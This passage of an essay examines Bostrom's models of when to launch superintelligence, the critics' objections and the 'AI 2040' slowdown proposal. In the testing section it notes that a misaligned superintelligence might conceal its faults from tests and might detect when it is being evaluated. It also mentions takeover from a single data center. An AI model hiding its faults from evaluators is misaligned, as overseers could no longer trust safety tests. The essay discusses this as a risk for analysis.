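Bostrom's refinements change the answer less than one might expect. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The wait rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. It drops to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if people are also moderately averse to gambling with their lives. Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst-off favors an earlier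 launch.

The assumption that 2.5 percent of people die each year matters far more. The real figure is 62 million out of 8.2 billion, or about 0.75 percent. People alive today do have about 40 years left on average, but most of them will die decades from now, when today's young people are old. A constant 2.5 percent rate counts many of these deaths too early, which exaggerates the harm from a short delay. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, using 0.75 percent lowers P* from 19 percent to about 6 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait becomes about ten years instead of eight months, even if the death rate rises somewhat as today's population ages.

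### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may speed up once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can study it directly, adjust it and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns.

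In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls 5 percent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first three or four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the starting risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

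If people could also bring AGI forward, the best course at either starting risk would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" means getting to AGI quickly, then slowing down just before wide deployment, when each month of delay adds the most safety. But the burst of safety progress during the pause would cut the risk only by about half, from 50 percent to 26 percent or from 20 percent to 10 percent.

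The rates in this scenario are invented. If the burst of progress never came, rushing to AGI would only give researchers less time to prepare. The plan also requires someone to stop when the system is most valuable and competitors are close behind. Bostrom considers it least risky for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, but notes that the current lead is only a few months.

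### What a year of testing can teach

When a mistaken launch can't be undone, waiting has an additional value because it keeps open the choice of whether to launch while more evidence comes in.

A two-period example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose a new system has a 20 percent chance of having a fatal fault, and a year of testing would reveal it for certain. Let a safe launch that everyone alive today lives to see be worth 100. Ordinary life without superintelligence is then worth 3, since 40 years is about 3 percent of 1,400. The yearly death rate, rounded up, is 1 percent.

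| Policy | No fault (80% chance) | Fatal fault (20% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Test for a year, and never launch a faulty system | 99 | 3 | 79.8 |
| Test for a year, then spend ten years fixing any fault | 99 | 89 | 97 |

Finding the fault is worth almost nothing if nobody can fix it, because ordinary life has so little value under Bostrom's assumptions that there is little to protect. Testing is very valuable if researchers can use the result to make the system safe, and it is also valuable to anyone who cares about future generations. If humanity's survival without superintelligence were worth 50 instead of 3, the second policy would average 89.

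Real tests are less reliable. If they caught only half of all fatal faults, the average for the third policy would be 88. A misaligned superintelligence might also conceal its faults, and Häggström points to growing evidence that current models can already detect some features of their situation. If it did conceal them, passing a test would be only weak evidence that the system is safe.

Bostrom also models imperfect tests. The true risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely, and the chance of failing each test equals the risk at that moment. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6. In another, where research keeps making better progress after the first burst, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results give people a reason to launch, and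 the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 percent to 16.9. Testing can therefore save time when the alternative is a long precautionary pause, though advocates of speed usually assume it can only add months.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply the same reasoning to whole industries in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but might cause a disaster, and some of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back. Society becomes more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually at first and faster later, starting where the damage would be smallest. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster improvement can be a reason for slower adoption. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because they don't pay for all the damage.

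Gradual adoption works best against disasters that grow with the number of users. It would do less against a superintelligence that could take over from a single data center.

### Richer lives and longer lives

Bostrom's high limits depend mostly on longer lives rather than greater wealth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows why in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the gains made so far.

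Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as 10 percent more consumption is worth more than 1 percent of the value of being alive. Jones starts with a year of life worth six times a person's annual consumption. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because 1 percent of that value equals the 10 percent gain in consumption.

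| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Economists often use values in this range, so the model can support either accepting a one-in-three risk of extinction or a very cautious policy, depending on the value chosen. When Jones also assumes that AI reduces mortality, the acceptable risk rises sharply. The benefit and the risk are then both measured in years of life, so it no longer matters much how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. The case for accepting a large risk of extinction for the sake of today's population therefore depends mainly on AI improving medicine, and the evidence for that from present AI is still thin.

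### The objections to Bostrom's paper

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The reader who found the misprint pointed out, in a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that the simple test therefore treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. The reader argued that most people would find the second option horrible. The first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because in the second the surviving 3 percent could have children.

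Bostrom replied that the simple test shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models account for more factors. He added that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to a deal in which a few live for centuries while everyone else dies. The first reply is fair, but the later models still allow very large risks. The reader calculated that if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls 5 percent a year, the timing rule leads to a launch when the risk reaches 32 percent. The distinction between killing and allowing doesn't help much either, because a company that launches a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology to progress.

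Counting future generations changes the results a lot. The same reader reran the timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table where waiting reduces the risk.

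Bostrom answered that he does not hold the narrow view himself, but thinks it deserves some weight among other moral views and is worth working out separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He argued that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily to old age. A defender of Bostrom's approach cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. But the rerun shows that people don't have to rate it that way to prefer a much longer wait, as long as they would give up a tenth of an enormous gain.

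Bostrom measures years of life and their quality. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom does consider family ties in his paper, but he argues that concern for grandchildren is a reason to wait, concern for grandparents is a reason to hurry, and the two roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that this still covers only relatives who are already alive.

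He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these gambles. He expects most to reject even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's allowance for risk aversion is modest. If it is applied directly to years of life, someone with 40 years left would take a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 more years. Many people would refuse, and the studies behind the allowance did not include questions about living for centuries.

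Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom's paper leaves out consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom had told Kulveit that analyzing a patient's options does not take the decision away from the patient. That is true, but a heart patient risks only one life, while a few companies or governments could make the decision about superintelligence for everyone.

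Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability by publishing calculations that favor speed while saying they support no particular policy. The criticism is partly justified. Bostrom clearly states the limits of his calculations, but he also writes without qualification that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence. Häggström makes the paper sound more extreme than it is when he says it sometimes favors an immediate launch at a 95 percent risk. That happens only in the simplest models. In the version with risk aversion, people should never launch at that risk if research makes no progress.

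Other readers questioned the benefits. One asked whether everyone would get the longer life. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires did, the average would barely rise above 40 years and almost no risk would be worth taking. In a less extreme case, where one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest still got 40, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk would still be 77 percent, though the other nine would be taking that risk for no benefit. Bostrom conceded that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point.

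A more damaging objection is that some outcomes may be worse than death. The test treats extinction as the worst outcome, but one reader feared that a superintelligence loyal to a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude. If that were likely, even a successful launch could leave most people worse off.

Effective treatments for aging might also be developed without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that they would justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. A reader complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are. Bostrom answered that progress on longevity has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

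### A plan to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed a much longer delay than most of those in Bostrom's tables. *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays it by ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the scenario's six authors, said the delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

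Axios' *First look* describes the main terms. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown," in which each could check that the other was complying. Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence in small steps. They would publish almost everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their safety work.

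Neither the announcement nor the Axios report includes an estimate of how many people would die during the delay. At today's rate, about 620 million people, or 7.5 percent of the world's population, would die in ten years. If superintelligence in 2030 could have saved nearly all of them, the delay would result in hundreds of millions of deaths. Some people would accept an even greater loss of life. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI with no fixed end date.

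The plan still includes using AI in the meantime, however. According to a footnote in the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and the average person's wealth grows by about as much. Such growth would presumably improve medicine too, reducing both deaths and the additional benefit of superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers," and that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance. This is a reasonable answer to the cost-of-delay argument, because launching superintelligence sooner would save no lives if it killed everyone. But it leaves open how much a ten-year delay would improve safety.

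Bostrom's method can be used to judge that. Suppose that launching in 2030 would carry a 20 percent risk and that only people alive today count. If 7.5 percent of them would die during a delay to 2040, waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk to about 13 percent or less. At Bostrom's assumed death rate of 2.5 percent a year, the same delay would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk. The case against the plan is therefore much weaker with real death rates. A far smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay for someone who also counts future generations.

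Bostrom lists many ways a pause might still backfire. For example, a country could cheat, research could move into secret military programs, or computers could keep improving during the pause, so that ending it set off a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capability. A temporary pause could also become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water, each time for what seems a good reason. A false hold would then be irreversible too, since everyone alive today would die without the benefits.

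Bostrom is more open to a brief agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centers are idle. He would save it for when dangerous systems are about to appear, while the AI Futures Project would slow development over many years. Which is better depends largely on when safety research makes the most progress. Going slowly gives researchers time to find a fault before it can kill everyone, provided they can make the important discoveries step by step on weaker systems. If those discoveries require a nearly finished superintelligence, a decade of earlier restraint lets people die whom superintelligence could have saved, with little gain in safety.
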